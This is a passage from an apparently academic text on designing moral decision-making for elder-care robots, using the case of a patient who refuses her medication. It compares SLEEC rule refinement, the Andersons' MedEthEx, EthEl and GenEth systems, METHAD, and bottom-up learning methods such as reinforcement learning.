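A second reply is to limit where such robots make moral decisions. An objection inspired by the philosopher Julia Annas is that top-down design treats ethics like a computer manual, as though anyone who followed the steps would act well. An experienced doctor deciding which of two patients to treat first seems to rely on more than a manual could contain. Defenders of top-down design can accept this for hard decisions and still prefer explicit instructions for easy ones, where most people agree on the answer. In those cases, instructions make the robot's behaviour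 predictable and let people find out why it acted. When duties conflict, designers can weigh them using experience and judgement, which are all that anyone has to go on.

Many cases in care are easy in this sense. Hardly anyone thinks a robot should ignore a call for help or leave a bathroom door open. But easy and hard cases can begin in the same way. The woman says "no" to a statin one day and to an anticoagulant the next, and the robot has to tell which refusal is the hard case.

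The robot also cannot avoid the moral decision by leaving hard cases to people. Notifying the nurse is one of the three options in dispute, and the woman may consider it the worst. A robot that refers every difficult refusal to a human has already chosen disclosure over privacy.

### From a principle to a rule

The most developed reply to the objection that principles are too general is to refine each one into specific rules. Townsend and colleagues at the University of York set out a five-stage process for writing SLEEC rules, the rules with built-in exceptions that ALMI and similar robots use. They apply the process to a robot that helps someone dress at home, and it produces the rule about opening the curtains.

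The team first chooses principles, starting with a list by the philosopher W. D. Ross: fidelity, reparation, gratitude, non-maleficence (not harming people), benevolence, self-improvement and justice. Ross called these prima facie duties, meaning that each counts in favour of an act but another duty can outweigh it. The team adds others from law, professional codes and culture, such as privacy, and deliberately leaves the list unranked. For the dressing robot, the most important principles are the person's good, her autonomy and her privacy.

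In the second stage, the team looks for proxies, which are more concrete aims that stand in for part of a principle. Letting the person give instructions is a proxy for respecting her autonomy, and preventing others from seeing her undressed is a proxy for protecting her privacy. The team then matches these proxies to the robot's capabilities, such as recognising speech and controlling the curtains. This gives a first rule that the robot opens the curtains when she tells it to.

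In the third stage, carers, lawyers, users and others look for ways this rule could go wrong. If she is undressed, people outside might see her. In the fourth stage, the group treats this as a conflict between autonomy and privacy and judges which matters more while someone is dressing. They choose privacy and add an exception to the rule. If she is undressed, the robot leaves the curtains closed and explains why.

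In the fifth stage, the group checks the effects of the new version. It protects her privacy but reduces her autonomy, and being refused in her own bedroom may upset her badly. Because this is a new concern, the group returns to the third stage and adds a second exception to the rule, so that the robot opens the curtains if she is highly distressed. The group continues until another round would not make anyone more confident in the rule.

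Townsend and colleagues think that applying a principle always takes judgement, and that a new case can lead people to revise the principle itself, so they do not claim to be deducing rules from principles. They also admit that nobody can be sure of having found every exception. In one of their examples, the robot must close the curtains before dressing someone, unless she lives on the third floor or above. If a block of flats were later built across the road, neighbours might be able to see in even at that height, and the rule would need changing.

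### How software finds faults in the rules

Rules in a formal language have an advantage over principles because software can search the rules for faults. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) describes one such program. The rules permit some possible histories of timed events, called "traces", and forbid others. The program uses logic to work out whether a trace of a given kind can exist.

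The program is also the subject of *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), which lists five kinds of fault:

- a rule that can never apply without some rule being broken
- a rule that conflicts with others only in certain situations
- a redundant rule, which the other rules already imply
- a set of rules so restrictive that the robot cannot do something it should
- a set of rules so loose that the robot could obey them all and still do something it shouldn't

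Feng and colleagues give a small example of rules that are too restrictive. When someone falls, the robot must call for support within 10 minutes, and it must leave within 15 minutes of calling. The designers also want it to be able to stay with the person for at least half an hour. But the robot must leave no later than 25 minutes after the fall, so the rules never allow a half-hour stay. A reader could easily miss this conflict because neither rule mentions how long the robot should stay.

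Conflicts that arise only in certain situations are harder to find, because each rule may work well most of the time. The program searches for a sequence of events in which one rule has just taken effect but another already blocks the response the first requires. ALMI's rules for falls and smoke alarms conflict in this way.

Feng and colleagues analysed 233 rules from nine case studies, including ALMI and a dressing robot, and found 62 faults that the rules' writers had missed when they reviewed and agreed on the rules by hand. The dressing robot's 31 rules had 39 exceptions between them, which suggests how quickly refinement produces more than a person can check. The writers were an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers, all co-authors of the paper, and nobody took part as a person who receives care.

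Reading the results can also take expertise. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) notes that people without technical training struggle to interpret an older checker's output, and presents a tool that uses a language model to help them. Software can show that two rules conflict, but a nurse or a patient may be better placed to decide which rule should take priority, so they need to be able to understand the output.

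### A rule for the declined tablet

*Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (Townsend, Parnell and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a robot whose user refuses her medication. If the medication is critical and urgent, such as an asthma inhaler, the robot administers it and calls for support immediately. If it is critical but less urgent, such as an antibiotic, the robot waits two hours before doing so. If it is not critical, such as a vitamin, the robot accepts the refusal, but calls for support after ten refusals in a row.

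These rules are specific enough to program, but they don't include a check on whether the person is competent to refuse. Once a medicine counts as critical, the robot must give it even if the person refuses. For the 82-year-old, that would mean treating a competent adult against her will. Townsend, Parnell and colleagues present the case as hypothetical and do not claim that its choices are morally correct. They leave it to future work to gather the views of the people involved, such as doctors, nurses and carers.

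Translating the rules into the formal language also changed them. In the English version, a critical medicine of moderate urgency has to wait two hours. In the formal version, the longer limit applies only to low urgency, so the robot must administer a medicine of medium urgency within one minute. A check for conflicts might not catch this change, because a rule can be consistent and still differ from what its writers meant.

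A rule for the 82-year-old could treat danger as a reason to inform her, and sometimes the nurse, but never as a reason to force the tablet on her. The table below puts the conditions in order to avoid the ambiguity of "unless". When she declines, the robot uses the first row that fits.

| Condition | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| The nurse has agreed that she may skip this tablet today | Accepts the refusal |
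| Missing the dose is dangerous, and she seems confused about the tablet even after an explanation | Notifies the nurse, and tells her that it is doing so |
| Missing the dose is dangerous, and she understands this | Notifies the nurse if she has agreed to such reports; otherwise reminds her once in 15 minutes, then accepts |
| She has asked the robot not to take no for an answer | Reminds her every 30 minutes, up to three times, then accepts |
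| None of these | Tells her what the tablet is for, reminds her once in 30 minutes, then accepts |

Under this table, if a patient refuses her statin, the robot reminds her once more. If she refuses her anticoagulant, understands the danger of missing it, and has not agreed to have refusals reported, the robot accepts her decision and does not tell the nurse. Some readers will find this too permissive, but they can see which row they disagree with.

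Designers could also check the table against the rest of the robot's rules. Suppose the care agency requires the robot to tell the nurse whenever anyone misses three doses in a row, and another rule forbids it to report refusals unless the table requires it. The two rules first conflict when the woman declines her statin for the third time in a row, because the robot must then both report her and stay silent. Software could find this conflict before the robot arrived in her home. The agency would then have to drop its rule or ask her to consent to the reports.

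### Which problems refinement solves

Refinement deals best with conflicts between considerations. It requires people to decide in advance which consideration should prevail in a particular situation, and it lets software check for conflicts they missed. The software checks only for consistency, so it would not flag a consistent set of rules that made a robot bully everyone.

A more specific rule solves only part of the problem of interpretation. It replaces "harm" with "missing the dose is dangerous", which a pharmacist can enter for each medicine. But to apply "seems confused", the robot must still tell confusion from irritation by a few words and a facial expression.

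Measurement becomes easier because people do it beforehand and can take their time. Whoever wrote "up to three times" weighed her annoyance against her health, even without putting a number on either. In the burning house, though, refinement doesn't help anyone choose *w*, and only ensures that somebody has to choose it before the fire.

Disagreement about theories often matters less when people discuss a specific rule. A utilitarian might accept the row about understood danger because people who fear being reported may hide their tablets, and a Kantian might accept it because the decision belongs to the woman. Townsend and colleagues concede in their 2022 paper that when people cannot agree even on a rule, more discussion may expose deeper disagreement. Calinescu and colleagues conclude that if the people involved cannot settle on requirements, cancelling the robot can be a good outcome.

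The table is still incomplete. Suppose the nurse has agreed that the woman may skip her water tablet on days when her daughter takes her out, and the robot's calendar shows an outing today. At ten o'clock the daughter rings to say her car won't start. The first row of the table still appears to apply, so the robot accepts a refusal that the nurse never agreed to. A designer can easily add "unless the outing is cancelled", but they have to think of it first.

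## Can a machine learn a principle from ethicists' verdicts on cases?

People can often judge a case without being able to state the rule behind their judgement. A nurse may be sure that one patient's refusal deserves another conversation and another's does not, yet struggle to explain the difference. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built a series of programs that work out a rule to fit ethicists' verdicts on cases. Several of these programs deal with people who refuse treatment or medicine.

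### Duties without a ranking

The Andersons had already programmed Jeremy, which adds up pleasures, and concluded that no single principle was adequate for moral decisions. They turned to Ross's prima facie duties, each of which can be outweighed by another. When duties conflict, Ross tells people to use their intuition. Anderson and colleagues object that this lets people rationalise whatever they feel like doing, since they can always claim that the duty on their side matters most. The researchers wanted a decision principle, a rule for which of two actions is preferable when duties conflict.

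For medicine they used a shorter list, from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979). It contains non-maleficence (not harming the patient), beneficence (doing the patient good), justice and respect for autonomy. The last reflects a move away from paternalism and towards giving patients a more active role.

A patient needs more than competence to make a fully autonomous decision in this sense. She must also understand her condition and the likely results of going without treatment, and be reasonably free of outside pressures, such as a lack of money, and inner ones, such as pain, the effects of medication or an irrational fear. An 82-year-old who declines a tablet because she thinks it is a vitamin may be competent, but her decision is not fully autonomous.

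### Four cases out of eighteen

MedEthEx, which the team described in 2006, advises a health worker whose competent adult patient has refused a recommended treatment. The worker can try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal as final, but cannot force the treatment. The team left the principle of justice out of this dilemma.

Each action gets a score for each of the three remaining duties. For non-maleficence, 2 means the action will probably prevent severe harm, and -2 means it will probably lead to preventable severe harm. Beneficence is scored on the same scale, but for changes in the patient's quality of life. For autonomy, trying again always scores -1. Accepting a refusal scores 2 if the refusal is fully autonomous and 1 if it is not.

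The harm at stake can be absent, moderate or severe, the benefit at stake can be absent, moderate or great, and the refusal is either fully autonomous or not. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases. The team trained the program on four of them:

- A patient refuses an antibiotic for an infection that will probably kill him without it, because of long-standing religious beliefs. The worker should accept this, since the decision is fully autonomous and concerns his own body.
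- A patient has a virus that will pass by itself, and refuses a medicine that could only ease some symptoms. He has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. The worker should accept this too, because so little is at stake.
- A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain. He has convinced himself that he has no cancer. The worker should try again.
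- A patient refuses safe surgery to remove a large growth from his face. Years of rejection have left him depressed and resigned to being an outcast. The worker should try again, because the operation could transform his life.

In the table below, each set of three numbers gives the scores for non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy, in that order. The last column shows the right action's scores minus the wrong action's.

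| Refused treatment | Try again | Accept | Verdict | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | (2, 2, -1) | (-2, -2, 2) | Accept | (-4, -4, 3) |
| Virus medicine | (0, 1, -1) | (0, -1, 1) | Accept | (0, -2, 2) |
| Chemotherapy | (1, 1, -1) | (-1, -1, 1) | Try again | (2, 2, -2) |
| Surgery | (0, 2, -1) | (0, -2, 1) | Try again | (0, 4, -2) |

### How the program finds the rule

MedEthEx learns by inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that produces logical rules from examples. It searches for a rule that is true of the four differences in the table and false of the four produced by swapping the right and wrong actions. Swapping the actions reverses every sign, so the antibiotic case becomes (4, 4, -3).

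The program starts with the most general rule possible, under which every action is preferable to every other, so it covers wrong answers as well as right ones. Each clause of the rule sets a minimum for each of the three differences, starting at -4, the lowest possible value. The program raises these minimums until the clause excludes every swapped case. If this leaves a genuine case uncovered, the program adds another clause for it.

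Raising the minimum for autonomy to 3 is enough for the antibiotic case, because no swapped case has an autonomy difference above 2. That clause doesn't cover the other three genuine cases, so the program adds a clause for each of them.

| Clause added for | Non-maleficence at least | Beneficence at least | Autonomy at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | -4 | -4 | 3 |
| Virus medicine | -1 | -3 | -1 |
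| Chemotherapy | 1 | -4 | -2 |
| Surgery | -4 | 3 | -2 |

One action is preferable to another if the differences between them meet all three minimums in at least one row. In Anderson and colleagues' English translation of the whole rule, a health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would violate either non-maleficence at all or beneficence severely. This agrees with Ross's view that the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to help, although nobody had programmed that view in.

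Suppose a nurse consults MedEthEx about the 82-year-old woman. The tablet she has declined would prevent some harm but would not make her feel better, and she thinks it is a vitamin. Trying again scores (1, 0, -1) and accepting her refusal scores (-1, 0, 1). Subtracting the second from the first gives (2, 0, -2), which meets every minimum in the chemotherapy row. The reverse difference, (-2, 0, 2), fails in all four rows, so the program advises the nurse to try again.

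The four training cases don't strictly determine this verdict. The chemotherapy patient stood to lose some benefit as well as suffer some harm, whereas the woman would lose no benefit. A stricter minimum of 1 for beneficence in that row would also fit all four training verdicts, but it would produce no verdict for her. MedEthEx produces one because it searches for the least specific rule that fits, and so restricts as few duties as it can. Its verdict is in effect a guess, though ethicists agreed with it in this case.

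The rule gave the accepted answer in the other 13 cases not used for training, too. The worker should always accept a fully autonomous refusal. The table shows the verdicts for refusals that are not fully autonomous.

| Harm at stake | No benefit at stake | Some benefit | Great benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Accept | Accept | Try again |
| Some | Try again | Try again | Try again |
| Severe | Try again | Try again | Try again |

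Learning 14 verdicts from four is less impressive when they are laid out in this grid, because a person could read the rule off it. The result also depended heavily on the choice of examples. Without the surgery case, the same procedure would have put no limit on how much benefit a patient could lose through a poorly informed refusal, and it would have advised the worker to accept the refusal of surgery.

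### Why weights are not enough

A simpler program would give each duty a weight, multiply each difference by its weight and add up the results. The Andersons proved that no such program can reproduce the four verdicts, and the proof is short. Let *n*, *b* and *a* be the weights of non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy. For the right action to win in every case, all of these must hold:

- antibiotic: -4*n* - 4*b* + 3*a* > 0
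- virus medicine: -2*b* + 2*a* > 0
- chemotherapy: 2*n* + 2*b* - 2*a* > 0
- surgery: 4*b* - 2*a* > 0

Adding the antibiotic line to twice the chemotherapy line gives -*a* > 0, so autonomy must have a negative weight. But adding twice the virus line to the surgery line gives 2*a* > 0, which requires a positive weight, so no weight for autonomy can satisfy all four lines.

The difficulty comes from how the ethicists treat autonomy. They accept a fully autonomous refusal even if the patient will die, but they don't accept a less autonomous one if it would lead to moderate harm. The two levels of autonomy are only one point apart on the scale.

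A different scale would remove the problem. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored 10 instead of 2, weights of 2 for non-maleficence, 1 for beneficence and 1.5 for autonomy would reproduce all 18 verdicts. The proof therefore shows only that no weights work with the original scores. But a designer who chose 10 would have to know beforehand that fully autonomous refusals need separate treatment, which the logical method learned from the verdicts.

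### A machine that reminds and notifies

The Andersons next used the learned rule in EthEl, an elder-care system that acts on its own instead of advising a person. According to UConn Today's *The Ethical Robot*, they put such a rule into Nao, a toddler-sized robot, to determine how often the robot reminds people about medicine and when it notifies an overseer such as a doctor.

For each medicine, the overseer enters the time to take it, the most harm that could result from missing it (none, some or considerable) and the number of hours before that harm would occur. The overseer also enters the size and timing of the expected benefit. As time passes, EthEl raises the scores for reminding the patient and lowers the scores for staying silent. Once the patient has disregarded a reminder, it also raises the scores for notifying and lowers the scores for not notifying. EthEl acts when acting is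 preferable under the rule, with "notify" replacing "try again".

Suppose the woman refuses her anticoagulant at the prescribed time, and the doctor has entered that a missed dose will cause considerable harm within 12 hours. If the harm score rises steadily from 0 to 2 over that period, then after three hours notifying scores 0.5 for non-maleficence and not notifying scores -0.5. The difference of 1 meets the minimum in the chemotherapy row, so EthEl notifies the doctor. For her statin, the doctor might enter that each missed dose causes no harm but loses some benefit. The difference in benefit is then at most 2, and the surgery row requires 3, so EthEl never notifies anyone, even if the woman refuses the statin every day for a year.

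This calculation treats her refusal of the anticoagulant as less than fully autonomous. If she understands the danger and has made up her mind, the autonomy difference for notifying is -3 instead of -2, and no row allows notification, however many hours pass. The result therefore depends on a single point on the autonomy scale, but the doctor's inputs don't include whether she understands the danger.

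When the Andersons later rebuilt the medication rule, they narrowed the autonomy scale to -1 and 1. Every refusal now counts the same, and one degree of harm is enough to justify notifying the overseer. A nurse following MedEthEx would respect an informed refusal even if the patient would die as a result, but a robot following the newer rule would report that refusal. The report may not force anything on the patient, since the doctor can still respect her wishes, but if she has not agreed to such reports, she may object to the disclosure itself.

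### Finding the duties as well

*GenEth*, the program with which the Andersons rebuilt the medication rule, starts without any duties, unlike MedEthEx, whose duties the team chose in advance. An ethicist enters a case, picks the right action and names the features that matter, such as harm. The program then infers a duty to increase or reduce each feature (Anderson and Anderson, 2014).

The program also checks for contradictions. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, either a verdict is wrong, a relevant feature is missing, or the scale is too coarse. The program prompts the ethicist to determine which.

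The program learns the medication rule from four cases. In the first, the patient would come to harm without the medicine, so the ethicist judges that the robot should notify the overseer, and the program infers a duty to minimise harm. In another, the patient refuses a medicine that would only make her a little more comfortable, and the ethicist judges that the robot should not notify anyone. Because notifying would do slightly more good, no duty recorded so far supports this verdict. The program prompts the ethicist for a reason, and the ethicist adds respect for autonomy.

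The next patient refuses a medicine that would clear up debilitating symptoms. The right action is to notify, but the case scores the same as that of the patient who would lose a little comfort, so the ethicist widens the scale for benefit. The last patient would also lose only a small benefit, but she does not respond to the reminder at all, so someone should check on her. Her case again scores the same as a refusal, so the ethicist adds a duty to maximise interaction.

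GenEth thus uses software to do part of what Townsend and colleagues do through discussion, and it has a similar limit. It could learn that a cancelled outing changes the verdict on the water tablet only if an ethicist thought to enter such a case.

### A robot with seven duties

*A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) extended the method to all of a robot's behaviour and tried it in simulation and on a real robot. The slides for *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) explain how it works. The robot registers facts such as a low battery, a refused medicine, a patient who has not moved for a long time or a warning the patient has ignored. It uses these facts to score six possible actions on seven duties. Even charging the battery counts as a moral choice, because a robot with a flat battery cannot help anyone.

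The table gives the scores in one situation. All six actions score 0 on the three remaining duties, which are to minimise harm, minimise non-interaction and prevent immobility.

| Action | Honour commitments | Maintain readiness | Good to patient | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | -1 | 1 | -1 | 0 |
| Remind | 1 | -1 | -1 | 0 |
| Engage | -1 | -1 | -1 | 0 |
| Warn | -1 | 0 | -1 | -1 |
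| Notify | -1 | 0 | -1 | -2 |
| Seek task | -1 | -1 | 1 | 0 |

The robot reminds the patient, the only action that honours a commitment. Seeking a task would do her more good on these scores, so here the principle ranks keeping the commitment above doing more good. Notifying reduces the patient's autonomy more than warning does, a distinction that EthEl could not make.

The robot picks an action by comparing all six in pairs and sorting them from best to worst. Sorting works only if the comparisons never form a circle. Anderson and Anderson describe a principle of this kind as transitive, meaning that if one action is preferable to a second and the second to a third, the first is preferable to the third. But the four clauses of MedEthEx are not transitive.

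Suppose the woman, fully informed, declines a tablet that protects her from severe harm. Her options could have these invented scores: (-2, -2, 2) for accepting her refusal, (0, 0, 1) for reminding her and (2, 2, -1) for notifying the nurse. Under the MedEthEx clauses, reminding is preferable to accepting, notifying to reminding, and accepting to notifying. These preferences form a cycle, so a robot that sorted its options this way would have no best one and might switch between them, as Winfield's robot did between its two companions.

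MedEthEx doesn't have this problem because it compares only two actions, and neither does EthEl, which decides separately whether to remind and whether to notify. The eldercare robot has its own learned principle, which may well be free of circles. But a principle that gives the right answer in every two-way case can still fail when there is a third option, so designers need to check for circles before a robot uses the principle to sort its actions.

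### Testing the rules on other ethicists

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles with 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and cars that take control from their drivers. Five ethicists answered every question, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) matched the program's. On every question, a majority of the ethicists agreed with the program, and on 17 questions all five did.

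Two things inflate the headline agreement figure. About 60% of the questions were training cases, for which the program already had the verdict. One of the five ethicists also worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Among the other four, agreement was 95 out of 112, or 85%, and the lowest individual rate was 75%.

On training cases, the outside ethicists were checking the project's own verdicts. This check is useful because the method depends on ethicists agreeing, but it does not test whether the program generalises well. Guessing between two actions would produce about 50% agreement.

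The ethicists disagreed most about patients who refuse treatment, and agreed more clearly about medication reminders. The Andersons take some comfort from this, since they think a machine is less likely to act alone in an area as sensitive as treatment refusal. But the case of the woman who declines her tablet belongs to both areas, because it begins as a reminder and becomes a refusal of treatment when she says no.

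### An adviser trained on clinical cases

In *METHAD*, Meier, Hein and colleagues describe a later program that learns from ethicists' verdicts but stores the result as numbers instead of a rule. It advises on hospital dilemmas using the same biomedical principles. The program is a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of concepts with weighted links between them. For example, if a patient can make her own decisions, the value of the autonomy node rises, which may in turn affect a node for following her wishes.

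Each node in METHAD adds up its weighted inputs, converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped curve and passes it on. This repeats until the network settles. The output node's value is the recommendation, from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour), and 0.5 or more counts as approval. The proof about weights concerns a single weighted sum, so it does not apply to METHAD, which passes its sums through curves and further nodes.

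A genetic algorithm evolves the strengths of the links, breeding new sets from those whose recommendations come closest to the ethicists' verdicts.

The METHAD team used 69 cases from published collections, of which the most suitable were those that hospital ethics committees had discussed. They repeatedly trained the program on part of this set and tested it on the rest. METHAD agreed with the ethicists in 92% of training cases and 75% of test cases. The gap suggests that it fits its training cases better than it generalises to new ones, and the team thinks it would need hundreds more cases. GenEth's 85% is not directly comparable with METHAD's 75%, because most of GenEth's questions were training cases.

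In one example, a competent patient refuses a life-saving treatment. METHAD's recommendation to treat rises steeply at first because the benefits are very large and the risks small. It then falls as the effect of the patient's capacity to decide spreads through the network, and METHAD finally recommends against treatment. MedEthEx gives the same verdict on the antibiotic. Someone who disagrees with that verdict can point to a clause in MedEthEx's rule, but METHAD shows them only changing numbers, with no rule to dispute.

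Meier and Hein (2023), in *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making*, aim to reproduce what ethics committees usually recommend, though they concede that these committees' verdicts are not objectively correct. They expect programs like theirs to support, not replace, people's judgement, for instance by training medical students or giving families informal guidance.

### Misselhorn's objections

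Misselhorn calls the Andersons' work the most detailed and promising attempt to give a care system moral capacities, but thinks it has three basic faults: its reliance on ethical experts, its short list of duties and its rigidity towards individual people.

Ross started from the moral convictions of "thoughtful and well-educated people", whereas the Andersons rely on specialists. Misselhorn doubts that anyone can say what makes a person an expert in ethics, a subject in which specialists agree much less than in others. She also thinks that moral decisions need to be justifiable to the people they affect. For care robots, these are mainly care recipients, their relatives and their carers, so designers should ask them what matters.

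Misselhorn acknowledges that people's answers can be distorted. An old woman who feels useless may say that she doesn't deserve treatment, because hardship has lowered what she expects from life. Misselhorn would talk this over with the woman and others in interviews or focus groups, instead of letting experts decide for her.

Anderson and Anderson partly answer this objection by holding that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. They expect considerable agreement in the areas that matter, because people find it easier to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. But patients may not share the views that ethicists agree on. A better answer is that the algorithm does not depend on who supplies the verdicts. The Andersons could train the same algorithm on the shared judgements of old people and carers, so Misselhorn's objection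 is more to their use of ethicists' verdicts than to their method.

She argues that the duties of non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy cannot capture everything that matters in care. They do not separate physical health from mental wellbeing, and they leave out dignity, bodily integrity and the privacy of the data that a robot collects. This is a fair criticism of EthEl. It has less force against GenEth, which can add a duty whenever the existing scores do not distinguish two cases. The eldercare robot has seven duties, but privacy is not among them, and the program will prompt for it only if somebody enters two cases that differ only in privacy.

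The objection about rigidity is harder to answer. Once the program has learned its rule, it applies it to everyone. Two women might take the same anticoagulant and understand it equally well, but one would be relieved to hear that the nurse knows she has missed a dose, and the other would be furious. The robot treats them the same if they have equal scores.

The Andersons could add a feature for whether the person has agreed to reports, and the robot would then distinguish the two women. But the ethicists' verdicts would still determine how much a woman's agreement matters relative to the danger. Misselhorn thinks the woman herself should decide this, as she would in Misselhorn's hybrid design.

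### Top-down or bottom-up?

Misselhorn classes the Andersons' approach as top-down because it starts from moral principles, which the machine applies to cases. Badea (2022) lists GenEth, EthEl and MedEthEx as bottom-up in *Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS*, a paper on a different system for ranking actions by moral values. He points out that GenEth learns its ethical principles from examples.

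MedEthEx combines top-down and bottom-up methods. People give it three duties, and it learns an explicit rule for balancing them from verdicts on cases. It isn't strictly bottom-up, because a strictly bottom-up system would start without principles. Nor is it strictly top-down, since that would require a complete theory, and Ross's theory doesn't say which duty should prevail when duties conflict.

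MedEthEx therefore fits the definition of a hybrid, with a fixed framework and learned priorities. Misselhorn seems not to call it one because it finishes learning before it is used with any particular patient.

The disagreement arises because each label covers both where a machine's moral content comes from and what form that content takes when the machine acts. METHAD starts with principles but produces a network of weights, while GenEth starts with cases and produces principles. The Andersons had decided beforehand, though, that morality is a matter of satisfying duties to various degrees.

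People in a care organisation have to check the principle, and writing it as a set of clauses helps them do so. Software can confirm that the set never contradicts itself on a pair of actions, and a carer can trace a notification to the clause behind it and then to the case that produced the clause. Because the principle is learned from examples, nobody has to state in advance how much harm outweighs a poorly informed refusal.

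The Andersons' programs offer both advantages, but only after someone has turned the situation into scores. In MedEthEx, as in Jeremy, a person does this. A robot alone with the woman would have to decide whether accepting her refusal scores 1 or 2 for autonomy, and the rule has no clause for deciding this.

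## How can a machine be trained to act as a good carer would?

Bottom-up designers train a machine until it responds to "Oh, not that one today" much as a good carer would. They try to do this without using either the Andersons' scores or their rules.

### Moral skill without principles

This strategy appeals to moral particularists, who doubt that a given fact always favours the same action. Suppose the woman declines her tablet while her daughter is in the room. The daughter's presence may be a reason to mention the tablet again, since the daughter can explain what it is for, or a reason to keep quiet, since the woman may not want her daughter to know she takes it. A program that gives the daughter's presence a single fixed weight cannot treat it both ways. A neural network, which passes information through layers of simple connected units, can make the effect of one fact depend on the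 others.

Virtue ethics adds an account of how people acquire moral skill. Aristotle thought that young people could not have practical wisdom, because it requires knowledge of particular situations, which comes only with experience. *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (Stenseke, 2022) reviews attempts to build machines on this model. One idea, taken from Annas, is that people learn virtue through practice, much as they learn the piano. Another is that the virtues an agent needs depend on its role, so a self-driving truck needs different ones from a companion robot. A robot that hands out medicine would need patience and discretion more than courage.

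Research on children gives some reason to think this kind of learning is possible. Railton (2020) points out in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* that infants receive little instruction in language, yet they pick up its structure by forming expectations and correcting them. They learn about other people's goals and beliefs in a similar way. By three or four, they will question an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair. Railton suggests that general-purpose learning might also let machines detect the ethically relevant features of a situation, even without human feelings. But a robot trained on medication records has much less to learn from than a child who spends years living among other people.

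### Five ways to train a machine

Bottom-up methods differ in what designers supply and what the training changes.

| Method | What goes in | What training adjusts | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution in repeated games | Many varied programs and a way of scoring them | Which programs survive and breed | A strategy that does well against the others |
| Neural network trained on labelled cases | Descriptions of cases, each marked acceptable or unacceptable | The strengths of the network's connections | A verdict on a new case |
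| Imitation | Records of what carers did in each situation | The probability of each action in each situation | A policy, meaning a way of choosing an action in any situation |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Records of what carers did in each situation | A guess at what the carers were trying to achieve | A reward, which designers can use to train a policy |
| Reinforcement learning | A reward for each result, and a chance to practise | Estimates of how well each action turns out | A policy that earns a high reward |

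A well-known game shows how evolution can produce cooperation. Two programs play ten rounds, and in each round both choose whether to help the other. If both help, they get 3 points each, and if neither does, they get 1 each. If only one helps, it gets nothing and the other gets 5. Some programs always refuse, while others help at first and then copy their partner's last move.

Two copiers that meet earn 30 points each, and two refusers earn 10 each. When a copier meets a refuser, the copier earns 9 and the refuser 14. If programs meet at random and breed in proportion to their points, copiers spread once they make up more than one in 17 of the population, although nobody programmed them to value cooperation.

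Misselhorn grants that bottom-up models may teach us something about how morality evolved. But this game is clearly flawed as training for a carer. Its players benefit from helping because their partners can return the favour, and a frail woman of 82 has little to offer a robot.

In the doctoral thesis *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) considers evolution the most promising route to artificial moral agents. Gudmunsen argues that moral agents must be autonomous and that designed systems generally are not. Gudmunsen also hopes for machines with values of their own, which could help people notice specifically human biases. A care agency, however, would have good reason to avoid a robot whose values nobody chose.

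People need to supply the verdicts used to train a neural network. The philosopher Marcello Guarini trained small networks to classify actions as permissible or impermissible without giving them any principles. In this kind of training, software compares the network's output for each case with the human verdict, then slightly changes the connections that contributed to any error. A network for care might use how dangerous a missed dose is, how often the woman has refused and what she said to classify whether accepting her refusal is permissible.

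Guarini's results only partly support particularism. He concluded that a network can classify some cases without consulting principles, but that principles best explain how people revise their verdicts on cases.

In imitation learning, a robot learns from what good carers do rather than from judgments about what should be done. If carers usually accept a patient's refusal to take a statin, the robot will too. But it has learned only what they did, so it has little to go on when something new happens, such as a patient offering her tablet to her sister. Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to fix this by inferring the carers' aim from their behaviour, so that the robot can pursue that aim in new situations.

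However, many aims fit the same conduct. A carer may accept a refusal because she respects the woman's decision, or because she has six more people to visit before lunch. Wu and Lin (2017), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, add that recordings of people doing one particular job are expensive and may come from only a few people. They also cite an argument that the method struggles with norms that depend on what happened earlier, such as accepting a third refusal only if the nurse knows about the second.

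### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning needs no examples of good conduct, because the machine practises and receives a number after each action. It keeps an estimate, written Q(*s*, *a*), of the total reward that will follow if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. In a version called SARSA, which Wu and Lin use, the machine updates this estimate after every action:

new Q(*s*, *a*) = old Q(*s*, *a*) + α × [*r* + γ × Q(*s′*, *a′*) - old Q(*s*, *a*)]

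Here *r* is the reward the machine has just received, and *s′* and *a′* are the next situation and action. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The learning rate α sets how much a single experience changes the estimate. The expression in square brackets is the error in the old estimate, judged by what has happened since.

The numbers in this example are invented. When the woman declines her tablet, the robot can remind her, accept her refusal or notify the nurse. If she declines a second time, it can only accept her refusal or notify the nurse. The robot receives a reward of 3 for a reminder if she then takes the tablet and -1 if she declines again. It receives 1 for accepting a refusal and 0 for notifying the nurse, and either action ends the matter for the day. The learning rate is 0.5, the discount factor is 0.9 and all the estimates start at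 0.

| Day | What happens | Calculation | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | The robot reminds her and she declines again | 0 + 0.5 × (-1 + 0.9 × 0 - 0) | Reminding: -0.5 |
| Monday | The robot accepts her second refusal | 0 + 0.5 × (1 - 0) | Accepting a second refusal: 0.5 |
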